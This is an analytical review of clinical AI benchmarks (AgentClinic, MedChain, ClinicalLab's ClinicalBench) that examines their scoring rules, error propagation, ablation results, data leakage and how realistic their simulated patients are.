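| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Baichuan-M2 (medical) | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.36 | 0.50 |

GPT-5.2's win rate of 0.64 depends on which other models took part, so it is not the share of AgentClinic's patients that the model diagnosed. AgentClinic also contributes less than a tenth of the open-ended total, because larger benchmarks count for more. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first of the 12 models on the verifiable tasks, most of which are multiple-choice questions, and eighth on the open-ended ones. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two sets of rankings is about 0.55. Exam-style results were therefore a moderate guide to open-ended performance for this newer group,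 although most of the open-ended tasks are not consultations.

The guide to the code, MedARC's *Medmarks*, lists 214 AgentClinic cases, exactly twice the number in the paper, so anyone who repeats the run should check which cases the software loads.

Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists July 2025 accuracy scores for the MIMIC-IV cases on its page *Agentic medical interaction on AgentClinic-MIMIC OOD*. OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 50.6%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 48.4%, MedGemma 27B with 46.0%, DeepSeek R1 with 43.8% and Gemma 3 27B with 35.2%. The top score is about eight points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 42.9%, but the page doesn't give the patient model, prompts or turn limit, so the difference may not all come from better models. The comparison between MedGemma and Gemma 3 is more informative, because MedGemma is a version of Gemma 3 with further medical training.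 It scored almost 11 points higher.

Researchers have also begun to run AgentClinic on complete agent systems. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested OpenManus, built on Meta's Llama 4, and the commercial system Manus. None of these runs includes the leading models of late 2026, which may well score much higher. A high score from a new model on the MedQA cases would be hard to interpret, because the case files, including the diagnoses, have been openly available to download and train on. The MIMIC-IV cases are a better test for new models, since researchers must complete a training course to get access.

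## How does MedChain carry mistakes from one stage of care to the next?

MedChain scores five stages of care separately and passes the model's answers from each stage to the next, which should make it possible to see where a mistake starts and how many later stages it affects. AgentClinic gives a single score at the end of a consultation, which doesn't show whether a failure began with a question, a test or the reasoning. Liu and colleagues published MedChain at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

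### The five stages

| Stage | What the model receives | What it produces | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | Chief complaint | One of 19 first-level departments, then one or more of 156 second-level departments | Accuracy for the first level, IoU for the second |
| History-taking | Chief complaint, then the patient agent's replies | Questions and suggested examinations | IoU between the examinations it raised and those in the record |
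| Examination | The medical images in the case | A written report on the images | Share of the statements in the reference report that the model's report also contains |
| Diagnosis | Chief complaint, medical history, examination results, department | One or more diagnoses | Grade from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate) |
| Treatment | The same information and the diagnosis | One or more of 11 types of treatment | IoU |

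The history-taking score measures which examinations the doctor agent asked about or suggested, rather than the history itself. After the conversation, another language model lists these examinations, and the software compares the list with the record. The possible items are nine parts of a physical examination and ten kinds of test, such as CT or blood tests. Asking the woman with the clot about her flight wouldn't raise the score at this stage, though the answer might help with the diagnosis later.

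The instructions also conflict with the scoring. They tell the doctor agent to ask about as many examinations as possible, one or two per turn, but asking about any that are not in the record lowers the IoU. If the record contains four of the 19 items and the agent asks about all 19, it scores 4/19, or 0.21. An agent that ignored the instruction and asked about only three of those four would score 0.75.

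GPT-4o-mini scores the model's image report by splitting the reference report into separate statements and checking whether the image report contains each one. This measures only recall, so a long report with several invented findings can score as well as an accurate one.

The treatment categories are broad. They include surgery, medication, antibiotic therapy and physical therapy, and the model doesn't have to name a drug, a dose or an operation. The woman with the clot needs blood thinners, which would presumably count as "medication". A model that mistook the clot for a strained muscle and prescribed painkillers would also answer "medication" and get full marks for treatment.

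### What the later stages inherit

Liu and colleagues' prompts for the ordinary models connect the stages only loosely. The history-taking prompt contains the chief complaint but not the department that the model chose. The image prompt contains no information about the patient, and the model receives the case's images whether or not it asked for them. Only the prompts for diagnosis and treatment have places for earlier results.

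A wrong referral therefore doesn't restrict the questions or tests available to an ordinary model. If the model sent the woman with the clot to orthopaedics, the word "orthopaedics" would appear beside her symptoms and results at the diagnosis stage, and the model could disregard it. A missed test or a misread scan is probably more harmful, because the diagnosis depends on the findings.

The paper's appendix contains an example of a misread scan. A patient has fallen at work and hurt the right shoulder, and the opening notes already state that an X-ray showed a broken shoulder blade. MedAgent, one of the systems tested on this case, uses several copies of a model to discuss the patient as specialists. It made a mistake at the first step by choosing emergency medicine instead of surgery, the reference answer.

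At the image stage, MedAgent described a broken upper arm that surgeons had repaired with metal implants. The reference report describes a shattered right heel bone. Nothing else in the printed case mentions the heel, so the image may belong to another patient. By the diagnosis stage, MedAgent's specialists were discussing worn shoulder joints and a previous shoulder operation, neither of which is in the patient's notes. They reached no diagnosis, even though the notes they were given named the fracture. MedAgent then chose surgery as the treatment, which matched the reference answer.

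In this case a false finding seems to have displaced a true one, but the mistake didn't affect the final score. With only 11 types of treatment to choose from, a model can choose the right one without correcting a wrong diagnosis.

### The records and the patient

The iiYi website has more than 20,000 case records. Liu and colleagues removed the incomplete ones, which left 12,163 cases and 7,338 medical images with reports. About 40% or more of the cases therefore have no image, so the examination stage can apply to only part of the collection.

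Five senior physicians, each with more than ten years of experience, reviewed a random sample of 6,000 cases. They judged the accuracy of the history, the choice of tests, the diagnosis, the treatment and the clinical relevance of the case, among other things. They passed 94.7% of the cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between reviewers beyond chance, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. If that figure refers to the pass-or-fail verdict, two reviewers agreed about 98% of the time.

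The pass rates for individual criteria ranged from 92.9% to 97.2%. The overall rate is higher than the lowest of these, so a case could evidently pass while failing one criterion. Liu and colleagues corrected or removed the roughly 320 cases that failed. The panel did not read the other 6,163 cases, which would contain about 330 more failures if they failed at the same rate.

The paper's sample case describes an 8-year-old patient with regular periods, an intrauterine device and uterine fibroids, and files her under paediatrics. Her age is presumably missing a digit. A model that sensibly sent her to gynaecology would be marked wrong.

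Her CT report also ends with the words "Uterine fibroids, ovarian teratoma", which is exactly the initial diagnosis in the record. The patient agent isn't given the diagnosis, but it does have the examination results, so it could reveal the answer to a doctor agent that asks about the CT scan. The listed examinations also include a laboratory analysis of the surgically removed tumour, which no doctor could have had while taking the history. One record can't show how common such faults are, but a review of medical quality could easily miss them, because the history, tests and treatment may each be reasonable on their own.

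Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with 9 billion parameters, plays the patient. It runs on the researchers' own computers, which makes the benchmark easier to repeat than one that depends on a commercial model. Unlike AI Hospital and AgentClinic, MedChain has no separate examiner agent, so the patient agent also reports the test results.

### How good stages can add up to a poor result

If a model gets each of the five stages right 80% of the time, and success at one stage has no effect on the others, it would get all five stages right in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of cases. Out of 2,362 cases, about 1,890 would have no mistakes after the first stage, 1,512 after the second, 1,209 after the third, 967 after the fourth and 774 after the fifth.

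Liu and colleagues illustrate the same kind of decline with a diagram that follows 2,362 cases through MedChain. Faulty information from wrong answers passes into later stages, and accuracy falls as the stages accumulate. The paper gives no rule for deciding when a stage counts as correct, even though most of the scores are fractions. For example, a model that chooses one of two correct departments has an IoU of 0.5, and the number of cases that remain correct depends on whether that score counts as a success.

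A fall in the number of fully correct cases is also poor evidence that mistakes spread. In the calculation above, two thirds of the cases fail at some stage even though no mistake affects any other stage.

Now suppose that mistakes do spread, so the model is right 80% of the time after a correct stage but only 40% of the time after a wrong one. The share of fully correct cases is still 33%, because those cases never contain a mistake to pass on, but accuracy at the last stage alone drops from 80% to 67%. To detect mistakes that spread, researchers therefore have to compare the model's accuracy at a later stage when it is given its own earlier answers with its accuracy when it is given correct ones.

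### What the models scored

The table gives the single models' scores from the first version of the paper, on a scale from 0 to 1. LLaVA, Qwen2 and InternVL2 are small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Referral, first level | Referral, second level | History-taking | Examination | Diagnosis | Treatment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.568 | 0.305 | 0.356 | 0.502 | 0.460 | 0.405 | 0.433 |
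| GPT-4o-mini | 0.545 | 0.287 | 0.340 | 0.511 | 0.441 | 0.393 | 0.420 |
| InternVL2 | 0.481 | 0.194 | 0.465 | 0.449 | 0.474 | 0.290 | 0.392 |
| Qwen2 | 0.498 | 0.222 | 0.423 | 0.483 | 0.482 | 0.219 | 0.388 |
| LLaVA | 0.324 | 0.073 | 0.318 | 0.517 | 0.402 | 0.106 | 0.290 |

Four of the five models scored lowest in second-level referral, where even Claude reached only about 0.31. This task is part of the first stage, so almost no earlier output could have misled the models, apart from their own choice of first-level department. The list of departments probably contributes to the low scores, because it includes both "orthopaedics" and "trauma orthopaedics" under surgery. For the patient with the broken shoulder blade, the reference answer was orthopaedics, and a model that chose trauma orthopaedics would score zero.

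Claude and GPT-4o-mini did worse than Qwen2 and InternVL2 at history-taking, although they are generally stronger models. They may have asked poorer questions, or they may have followed the instruction to ask about many examinations more closely and lost marks for it. It isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone.

Claude's average of 0.43 combines a share of correct answers, three measures of overlap, a measure of recall and a grade, so it does not mean that Claude handled 43% of the patients correctly. The average weights all six columns equally, so diagnosis counts for a sixth of the total and referral, which has two columns, counts for a third.

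The diagnosis grade is particularly hard to interpret, because it runs from 1 to 5 while the published score runs from 0 to 1. If a grade of 1 becomes 0 and a grade of 5 becomes 1, Claude's 0.460 corresponds to an average grade of 2.8, a little below "partially accurate". If the researchers divided the grade by five, it corresponds to 2.3, which is closer to "mostly inaccurate". In that case, no model could score below 0.2.

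The revised version adds a model listed as GPT-o3. This model has no image score, so its average leaves out that stage and isn't comparable with the other models' averages. The average is enough to distinguish LLaVA from Claude, but the scores for individual stages are more useful for most purposes.

### Removing the chain

Liu and colleagues ran the comparison that can detect spreading mistakes. It was an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system to see what difference it makes. They removed three features of MedChain in turn and scored diagnosis and treatment again: the patient's personal information, the chain between stages and the conversation with the patient. MedAgent and MDAgent are multi-agent systems built on InternVL2.

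| System and stage | Full benchmark | No personal information | No chain | No conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgent, diagnosis | 0.4266 | 0.3274 | 0.4839 | 0.3315 |
| MedAgent, treatment | 0.3673 | 0.3754 | 0.4456 | 0.4109 |
| MDAgent, diagnosis | 0.4289 | 0.3283 | 0.4199 | 0.4295 |
| MDAgent, treatment | 0.3620 | 0.3161 | 0.4418 | 0.3627 |
| GPT-4o-mini, diagnosis | 0.4406 | 0.4272 | 0.5096 | 0.4988 |
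| GPT-4o-mini, treatment | 0.3930 | 0.3406 | 0.4423 | 0.4003 |
| InternVL2, diagnosis | 0.4759 | 0.3966 | 0.4768 | 0.4861 |
| InternVL2, treatment | 0.4472 | 0.2527 | 0.2903 | 0.3173 |

Six of these eight scores rose without the chain, and six rose without the conversation. In the revised paper, which reports ten scores, eight rose without the chain and seven without the conversation. Liu and colleagues conclude that both features make the benchmark harder in a way that reflects real clinical work.

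These counts treat all increases alike, even very small ones. MDAgent's two scores rose by only 0.0006 and 0.0007 when it no longer had to question the patient. The paper reports no margins of error. In its conference checklist, the revised version marks them as not applicable because the model weights came from official sources, but the source of the weights doesn't affect chance variation between cases. With about 2,400 test cases, a difference of more than 0.03 between two runs would be hard to attribute to the choice of cases.

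By that standard, removing the chain produced five clear score increases, of 0.05 to 0.08, and one clear decrease. This is reasonable evidence that the models did worse when they had to rely on their own earlier answers. Removing the conversation produced only two clear increases and two clear decreases. MedAgent's diagnosis score fell by almost 0.10 when the model received the information without having to ask. The evidence that conversation makes MedChain harder is therefore weak, unlike the evidence from AI Hospital's one-step baseline.

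One reason may be that the models didn't depend much on the conversation. In the shoulder case, the notes that came with the diagnosis task already contained the history and the X-ray finding, so a model could ask poor questions with little effect on its diagnosis.

The one clear decrease after removing the chain, in InternVL2's treatment score, is doubtful. The main results list 0.2903 as its score on the full benchmark, but the ablation lists 0.4472 for the full benchmark and 0.2903 without the chain. Neither the appendix nor the revised version explains the difference.

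If the main results are right, removing the chain left InternVL2's treatment score unchanged to four decimal places, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If the ablation is right, someone may have copied the wrong number into the main results. InternVL2 would then have the best treatment score of the five models, and its average would rise from 0.392 to 0.418, almost equal to GPT-4o-mini's. The ablation would also imply that correct earlier answers made InternVL2 much worse at choosing a treatment, for no obvious reason. Leaving this score out is safer until the researchers settle which figure is right.

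The first version also contains smaller inconsistencies. It gives GPT-4o-mini's average as 0.4442 in the text and 0.4195 in the table. The text reports that removing personal information lowered diagnosis scores by 3.0% to 13.4%, but the figures in the table work out to drops of 3% to 23%. Scores fell for all four systems, as one would expect when a doctor knows less about the patient.

### How much of the failure is inherited?

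The effect of inherited mistakes is clearest in GPT-4o-mini's results, because both of its scores changed by more than chance would explain. When the model had to build on its own earlier answers, it scored 0.44 for diagnosis and 0.39 for treatment. When it didn't, it scored 0.51 and 0.44. Inherited mistakes therefore lowered its scores by 0.05 to 0.07, but even without them it fell about 0.5 short of a perfect score.

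In their guide to MedChain's code, Liu and colleagues attribute the low averages of single models to "error propagation in sequential stages". The ablation suggests that error propagation plays a much smaller role. Most of the lost marks come from mistakes models make within a stage, strict or overlapping answer categories, and faults in the records. Scores are also low for referral, which comes first and so can't be affected by mistakes from an earlier stage.

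Anyone who reruns the benchmark also needs to check that each stage receives the model's own earlier answers, because the code has a separate program for each stage and each can run alone. A diagnosis score from a run that uses the correct earlier answers would belong in the "no chain" column, where GPT-4o-mini scored 0.07 higher.

Even a correctly chained score may overstate how far mistakes would travel in a hospital. An orthopaedic surgeon who suspects a clot in the lung can send the patient to another department, and a doctor who doubts a scan can ask a radiologist to look again. The ordinary models in MedChain can't return to an earlier stage. Liu and colleagues' multi-agent system, MedChain-Agent, adds a review after each stage, but in the shoulder case its reviewers approved an image report that described a broken shoulder blade when the reference report described a heel.

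## How does ClinicalLab test diagnosis across hospital departments?

Most models in MedChain did worst at choosing a department, and ClinicalLab focuses on departments. Yan and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that does well in one specialty also does well in the others, so their benchmark, ClinicalBench, takes cases from 24 departments. Because the model reads a written record and asks no questions, ClinicalBench measures how well it uses information a doctor has already collected.

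### Ten cases of each disease

Three senior clinicians and two AI researchers put together the 1,500 private records. The clinicians chose common diseases in each department, 150 in all, and picked ten representative cases of each. They also checked the medical content and went through the records twice to remove anything that could identify a patient. GPT-4 translated the cases into English, but Yan and colleagues ran all their tests on the Chinese originals.

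Including the same number of cases for each disease keeps a few common illnesses from dominating the score. It also means the score doesn't reliably predict how often a model would be right in a clinic, where some diseases are much more common than others.

### Eight tasks from one record

| Task | What the model receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Department guide | Chief complaint | One of 24 departments |
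| Preliminary diagnosis | Chief complaint, medical history, physical examination | A list of possible diseases |
| Diagnostic basis | Full case, preliminary diagnosis | Evidence for each possible disease |
| Differential diagnosis | Full case, preliminary diagnosis, diagnostic basis | Reasons for ruling out similar diseases |
| Final diagnosis | Full case, answers to the three tasks above | The diagnosis |
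| Principle of treatment | Final diagnosis | The general approach to treatment |
| Treatment plan | Full case, all the diagnostic answers, principle of treatment | Specific drugs, operations or other therapy |
| Imaging diagnosis | Written reports on the patient's scans | A diagnosis from those reports |

A wrong diagnosis can cause errors in later tasks, but a wrong referral can't, because none of the later inputs include the department. If a model decided that the woman with the clot had a strained muscle, it would have to state a principle of treatment from that diagnosis alone. For the treatment plan, it would see her full case again and might notice the mistake. Yan and colleagues did not repeat these tasks with correct earlier answers, so their results don't show how much such mistakes affect later answers.

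The full case can also reveal the diagnosis. The paper's sample record describes a middle-aged man with untreated hepatitis B who vomited blood after eating something hard. His CT report lists cirrhosis and swollen veins in the oesophagus. The endoscopy entry says that these veins ruptured and bled, and it names the two procedures doctors used to stop the bleeding. A model that reads this before giving its final diagnosis and treatment plan can copy much of both. MedChain's sample case has the same problem.

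### What the combined scores measure

ClinicalBench scores the department and both diagnoses by accuracy. For the other five tasks, it averages three measures of how similar the model's wording is to the doctors'. Yan and colleagues then combine these results into several new scores.

The Comprehensive Diagnostic Rate (CDR) is the share of cases in which the model gets both the department and the diagnosis right:

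CDR = (1/*N*) × Σ (*gᵢ* × *dᵢ*)

*N* is the number of cases. For case *i*, *gᵢ* is 1 if the department is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *dᵢ* is defined the same way for the diagnosis.

GPT-4 chose the right department in 61.47% of cases and the right final diagnosis in 54.20%, and its CDR was 33.27%. These percentages are enough to reconstruct how the 1,500 cases divide:

| | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Share diagnosed correctly |
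|---|---|---|---|
| Right department | 499 | 423 | 54.1% |
| Wrong department | 314 | 264 | 54.3% |

GPT-4 was as likely to diagnose a patient correctly after a wrong referral as after a right one. Its CDR equals the product of its two accuracies (0.6147 × 0.5420 = 0.333), and would have been higher if the same cases had tended to be hard for both tasks. Evidently, a vague complaint makes the department hard to guess but matters little once the model has the full record.

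For 15 of the 17 models, the CDR is slightly below the product, so their diagnoses were slightly less accurate when they chose the right department. InternLM2, an open Chinese model, got both the department and the diagnosis right in 471 cases, but about 494 would be expected if the two were unrelated. This may be because some complaints clearly indicate a department but not a disease. For example, a rash belongs in dermatology, but many diseases cause one.

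Yan and colleagues interpret GPT-4's CDR of 33.27% as the share of "end-to-end medical consultations" it can complete. This overstates the result, because the score doesn't cover questioning or treatment. A model could also raise its CDR by improving only at referral, without diagnosing any more patients correctly.

A second score, Acceptability, brings in the free-text answers:

Acceptability = CDR × average text similarity over the five free-text tasks

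GPT-4's published Acceptability score of 11.37 is its average text similarity, 34.17%, multiplied by 0.3327. The score is not the percentage of its answers that doctors would accept. With the same text scores, GPT-4 would have reached only about 34 even if it had chosen every department and diagnosis correctly.

The text scores also differ little between models. The ten models with the highest overall averages all have text similarity between 32% and 36%, so their Acceptability is roughly a third of their CDR. ChatGLM3, a small model that diagnosed only 38.4% of cases correctly, matched the doctors' wording about as closely as GPT-4 did. The formula averages the text scores over all cases before multiplying, so an answer that resembles the doctors' wording raises Acceptability even when its diagnosis is wrong.

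The third score, the Department Win Rate (DWR), should show how a model ranks against the others in each department. The printed formula is

DWR = (1/*m*) × Σⱼ [(1/*n*) × Σᵢ (*n* − (*rᵢⱼ* − 1))]

where *m* is the number of departments, *n* is the number of models and *rᵢⱼ* is the rank of model *i* in department *j*. The inner sum runs over all the models, so the result no longer refers to any one of them. With 17 models, the terms in each department run from 17 down to 1 and average 9, so every model would have a DWR of 9.

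The published values run from 1.39 to 14.91, so Yan and colleagues must have used a different formula. The values fit a score of 18 minus the model's rank, averaged over departments. Allowing for rounding, they add up to 153, as they should under that rule, and each is a whole number divided by 23. The divisor suggests that one of the 24 departments is missing from the calculation.

Under this rule, InternLM2's DWR of 14.91 means an average rank of about 3.1. The score depends on which models are compared. DISC-MedLLM and BianQue-2 came last in almost every department, and removing them would lower every other model's DWR by about two points, even with the same answers.

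### Results for 17 models

The table gives the 2024 results in percent, except for DWR. The average covers nine scores, one for each of the eight tasks and one for following instructions in the department task.

| Model | Department | Preliminary diagnosis | Final diagnosis | CDR | DWR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | 64.47 | 78.20 | 51.13 | 31.40 | 14.91 | 51.98 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 62.07 | 69.13 | 50.00 | 30.13 | 14.48 | 50.63 |
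| Yi-34B | 58.80 | 72.60 | 48.33 | 26.13 | 14.30 | 50.53 |
| GPT-4 | 61.47 | 71.47 | 54.20 | 33.27 | 12.70 | 49.45 |
| Qwen-72B | 63.67 | 73.33 | 53.33 | 33.07 | 11.96 | 48.92 |
| HuatuoGPT2-34B (medical) | 59.20 | 70.60 | 47.67 | 27.13 | 10.17 | 48.42 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 53.73 | 74.00 | 44.80 | 21.53 | 10.96 | 47.85 |
| Claude 3 | 58.93 | 62.93 | 49.93 | 27.27 | 9.30 | 47.22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.80 | 57.27 | 47.13 | 24.27 | 9.96 | 46.14 |
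| ChatGLM3-6B | 46.40 | 58.00 | 38.40 | 15.93 | 9.96 | 45.19 |
| WiNGPT2-14B (medical) | 42.13 | 57.33 | 46.87 | 16.53 | 8.57 | 43.20 |
| PULSE-20B (medical) | 54.93 | 49.20 | 41.53 | 20.87 | 9.00 | 39.88 |
| BlueLM-7B | 45.33 | 44.67 | 36.00 | 16.73 | 6.26 | 39.12 |
| Spark-3 | 34.87 | 60.53 | 35.07 | 11.80 | 4.17 | 37.47 |
| Taiyi (medical) | 44.00 | 16.87 | 18.27 | 7.60 | 3.22 | 28.84 |
| DISC-MedLLM (medical) | 45.67 | 3.27 | 2.07 | 0.40 | 1.70 | 12.87 |
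| BianQue-2 (medical) | 0.07 | 2.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.39 | 4.50 |

All but one of the models scored lower on the final diagnosis than on the preliminary one, although they had more information by then. The drop probably comes from the form of the answer rather than from the added test results. The preliminary answer is a list of possible diseases, so a model probably gets credit if the right one is anywhere on it, but for the final answer it has to commit. That can be hard for a case like the man who vomited blood, where cirrhosis, high pressure in the liver's veins and the ruptured veins themselves are all reasonable diagnoses.

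GPT-4 scored highest on the final diagnosis, 0.9 points ahead of Qwen-72B. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, but the uncertainty is larger than that because a model that doesn't recognise a disease may fail all ten cases of it.

InternLM2 beat GPT-4 on the overall average partly because it followed instructions better. About a quarter of the department names that GPT-4 suggested were not on the list of 24, which accounted for 1.1 of the 2.5 points between them. The department task is also stricter than many hospitals would need. When GPT-4 could suggest three departments, the right one was among them in 86% of cases.

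Yan and colleagues conclude that general models diagnose better than medical ones, but the two weakest medical models are poor evidence for this. BianQue-2 chose the right department in one of 1,500 cases. Random choices from the list would have got about 62 right, so the model evidently wasn't answering in the required form. HuatuoGPT2, a fairer comparison, scored 47.67% on the final diagnosis, close to Yi-34B and GPT-3.5 but well below GPT-4.

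### Can 60 cases rank the models in a department?

No model ranked first in every department. Yan and colleagues compare this to human doctors, none of whom masters every specialty. They used the department rankings to choose which models would play which specialists in ClinicalAgent, their multi-agent system.

Each department has about 62 cases on average. For a model that diagnoses half of them correctly, the margin of error is about 12 points, which is larger than most of the differences between the stronger models. The rankings use the average of all nine scores, which is more stable, but chance variation in the three accuracy scores alone still moves that average by about two points in either direction. The five leading models are only three points apart overall, so much of their order within a department could be due to chance.

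It would also be surprising if one model had won in every department. Even a model with a 90% chance of coming first in each department would have only a 9% chance of coming first in all 23 (0.9²³ = 0.09). A department's 62 cases also cover only about six diseases, so the model that ranks first in neurosurgery may do worse on other neurosurgical diseases.

Large differences are more believable. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship*, regrouped the 1,500 cases into 17 departments and had their own model, DxDirector-7B, work up each patient from a vague complaint. It led the other models in 14 departments, and its leads of 40 points in neurosurgery, 31 in oncology and 29 in pulmonology are very unlikely to be chance.

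DxDirector-7B was not the best model in dermatology, plastic surgery or psychiatry. Xu and colleagues suggest that diagnosis in these specialties depends on seeing and talking to the patient. That may make the cases harder for every model, but it doesn't explain why DxDirector-7B was outperformed, since the other models couldn't see the patient either.

### Newer models, and versions that ask questions

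Xu and colleagues later turned ClinicalBench into an interactive test. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each case so that the model being tested starts with only a vague complaint in the patient's own words. The model then asks for findings and test results, which a second copy of GPT-4o supplies from the patient's record.

*Beyond the Individual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also made the model gather the facts in a consultation before giving a diagnosis. *MedCollab* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept the written record and tested newer models on it. The table leaves out multi-agent systems.

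| Study | What the model starts with | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, 2024 | Full record | GPT-4 54.2% |
| Xu and colleagues, August 2025 | Vague complaint; asks for the rest | Llama 3 70B 38.9%; DeepSeek-V3 46.7%; DxDirector-7B 63.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | Start of a consultation | DeepSeek-V3.2 25.6%; 39.6% with step-by-step reasoning |
| Zhan and colleagues, March 2026, later revised | Full record | GPT-4o 65.5%; Gemini 3 Flash 66.1%; GLM-4.7 66.9%; Qwen3-Max 66.9% |

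DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 21 points lower than the older DeepSeek-V3, but it is unlikely to be that much worse at medicine. The two interactive tests differ in how the model gets its information and in the instructions it receives, and such choices can have a large effect. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by 14 points while the average consultation shrank from 20.5 turns to 6.4, so long questioning wasn't enough to produce a good diagnosis.

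DxDirector-7B's 17-point lead over DeepSeek-V3 shows that training for this kind of task helps a great deal, but not that the model has more medical knowledge. Xu and colleagues built this small model on Llama 2 and trained it on about 10,000 examples of working through a case from a vague complaint, while its rivals had only instructions in a prompt.

Xu and colleagues also counted how often each model asked the doctor to do something, such as examine the patient or run a test. DxDirector-7B made about three requests per case, compared with four to eight for the commercial models. Across their datasets, 97% to 98% of its requests were "useful". A request counts as useful if it appears in the original case report, so a sensible test that the original doctor didn't order would count as useless.

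The four full-record scores from Zhan and colleagues are within 1.4 points of each other, too close to rank. They are 11 to 13 points above GPT-4's 2024 score, but the prompts and the rules for matching disease names may also have changed. Oddly, GPT-4o, released in 2024, did almost as well as models released well over a year later. A multi-agent system built on GPT-4o scored 76.9%, so a ceiling on the benchmark doesn't explain this.

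The same four models chose the right department in 84.5% to 88.5% of cases, far above the best 2024 result of 64%. The two results probably aren't directly comparable, because the models in 2024 saw only the chief complaint, while Zhan and colleagues appear to have provided the fuller record. Their CDR is again close to the product of the success rates on the two tasks. For GPT-4o, 0.655 × 0.862 gives 56.5%, which matches the published figure. The fuller record made both tasks easier, but success on one still wasn't visibly linked to success on the other.

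### Are the records still unseen?

Yan and colleagues write that using private hospital records "completely eliminated" the risk that models had trained on the cases. This claim is reasonable for the models of early 2024, and private records are a clear advantage over AI Hospital and MedChain, whose cases come from a website. The claim became weaker as soon as the records left the hospitals. Yan and colleagues had sent out 30 copies by mid-July 2024, less than a month after publication, and 63 by the end of September, to researchers in several countries. They still claim in their NeurIPS 2025 abstract that ClinicalBench has no data leakage.

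Under ClinicalLab's *ClinicalBench Usage and Data Distribution License Agreement*, applicants may test models on the records but may not train on them or share them. Each copy carries a watermark with the applicant's details, which can identify the source if the copy turns up online but can't undo any training already done on the cases. Anyone who tests a commercial model through its maker's servers also sends the cases to that company.

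There is no direct evidence that a model has trained on ClinicalBench. The four newer models scored 11 to 15 points higher on it than on cases that Zhan and colleagues took from MIMIC-IV, which could be a sign of leakage. However, GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released a month before ClinicalBench appeared, also shows a 12-point gap. The ClinicalBench cases are probably just easier, or their diagnoses easier to match.

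The licence bars researchers from publishing modified versions of the records, so anyone who wants to check the interactive results has to rebuild the test from the original cases. The public code runs a model on the tasks, but a copy of its guide from March 2026 still listed the scoring program as "Coming soon". Each team that tests a new model may therefore have to write its own rules for deciding whether a diagnosis is right.

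## How closely do simulated patients resemble real ones?

If the patient agent in AI Hospital, AgentClinic or MedChain is easier to interview than a real patient, the doctor agent's score will be too high. The researchers' checks suggest that their patient agents rarely contradict the record. There is much less evidence that the agents behave like patients, and a large randomized study found that simulated users were poor substitutes for real people.

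### Three sets of instructions

Fan and colleagues describe AI Hospital's patient as cooperative and truthful, but say it may omit important details or give a biased account because it knows little medicine. They also say it should ask the doctor about anything it doesn't understand. The prompt they published is simpler, with instructions to keep replies short, follow the record and agree at once to any test. It has no instruction to forget, misunderstand or refuse, so such behaviour would have to come from the personality that GPT-4 invents for each case.

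AgentClinic's patient, which describes its symptoms only when asked, is also cooperative by default.

In MedChain, Liu and colleagues tell the agent to act as a standardized patient. It answers directly from the case, mentions examination findings only when asked, and says it doesn't know when the case contains no answer. Saying "I don't know" is safer than inventing a fact or reporting a normal result, but it can be unnatural. If the record of the woman with the clot left out her travel, the simulated patient would say she didn't know whether she had recently been on a plane.

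### What the checks measured

To check AI Hospital's simulated patient, Fan and colleagues had four models play the doctor and interview it about 50 cases, which produced 1,696 question-and-answer pairs. Two medical students judged whether each reply was relevant to the question and whether it agreed with the patient's record, and a third settled disagreements. They found every reply relevant. Between 98.1% and 99.7% of replies agreed with the record, depending on which model played the doctor, and about 16 replies in total contradicted it.

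A simulated patient can answer honestly from a record without behaving like a real patient. A program that looked up each question and returned the matching line would score 100% on both measures. A real patient has to understand the question, remember the answer and decide whether to mention it. If a doctor asks the woman with the clot whether she takes any medicines, she might say no because she doesn't think of the contraceptive pill as a medicine. The students would have had to mark that reply as dishonest, so a more lifelike patient could get a lower score.

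The record also makes the doctor agent's job easier. A doctor has already interviewed the patient, picked out the relevant facts and put them in order. The patient agent works from that version, whereas the original patient may have described events out of order and included many irrelevant details.

Schmidgall and colleagues had three doctors rate 20 AgentClinic dialogues from 1 to 10. The simulated patient averaged 6.7 for how realistically it played the case. The raters found it too wordy and disliked its habit of repeating the question. The doctor agent scored 6.2 for realism and 5.8 for empathy, partly because it went straight to the symptoms without a welcoming question. The raters' initials match those of three of the paper's authors. The raters also didn't score any real consultations for comparison, so it is hard to know how far 6.7 is from the score a real patient would get.

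The check on MedChain's simulated patient was even smaller. The panel of five physicians reviewed only the case records, and one senior physician rated the patient agent in ten simulated cases, on criteria that again mostly concern accuracy. The average scores were 4.0 out of 5 for agreement with the record, 3.9 for a coherent course of symptoms and 3.7 for accuracy about the effects of treatment. With ten cases, each average has a margin of error of more than half a point.

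### Does it matter which model plays the patient?

GPT-4's accuracy as the doctor in AgentClinic was 52% with a GPT-4 patient, 48% with a GPT-3.5 patient and 46% with a Mixtral patient. Schmidgall and colleagues think GPT-4 patients give more detail. When the doctor asked about recent infections, one GPT-4 patient mentioned several colds and a stomach bug. A GPT-3.5 patient, asked about muscle twitching, only restated the question as a denial. These examples are weak evidence because a patient without twitching has little to add. The differences in accuracy could also be due to chance, since each score has a margin of error of almost seven points.

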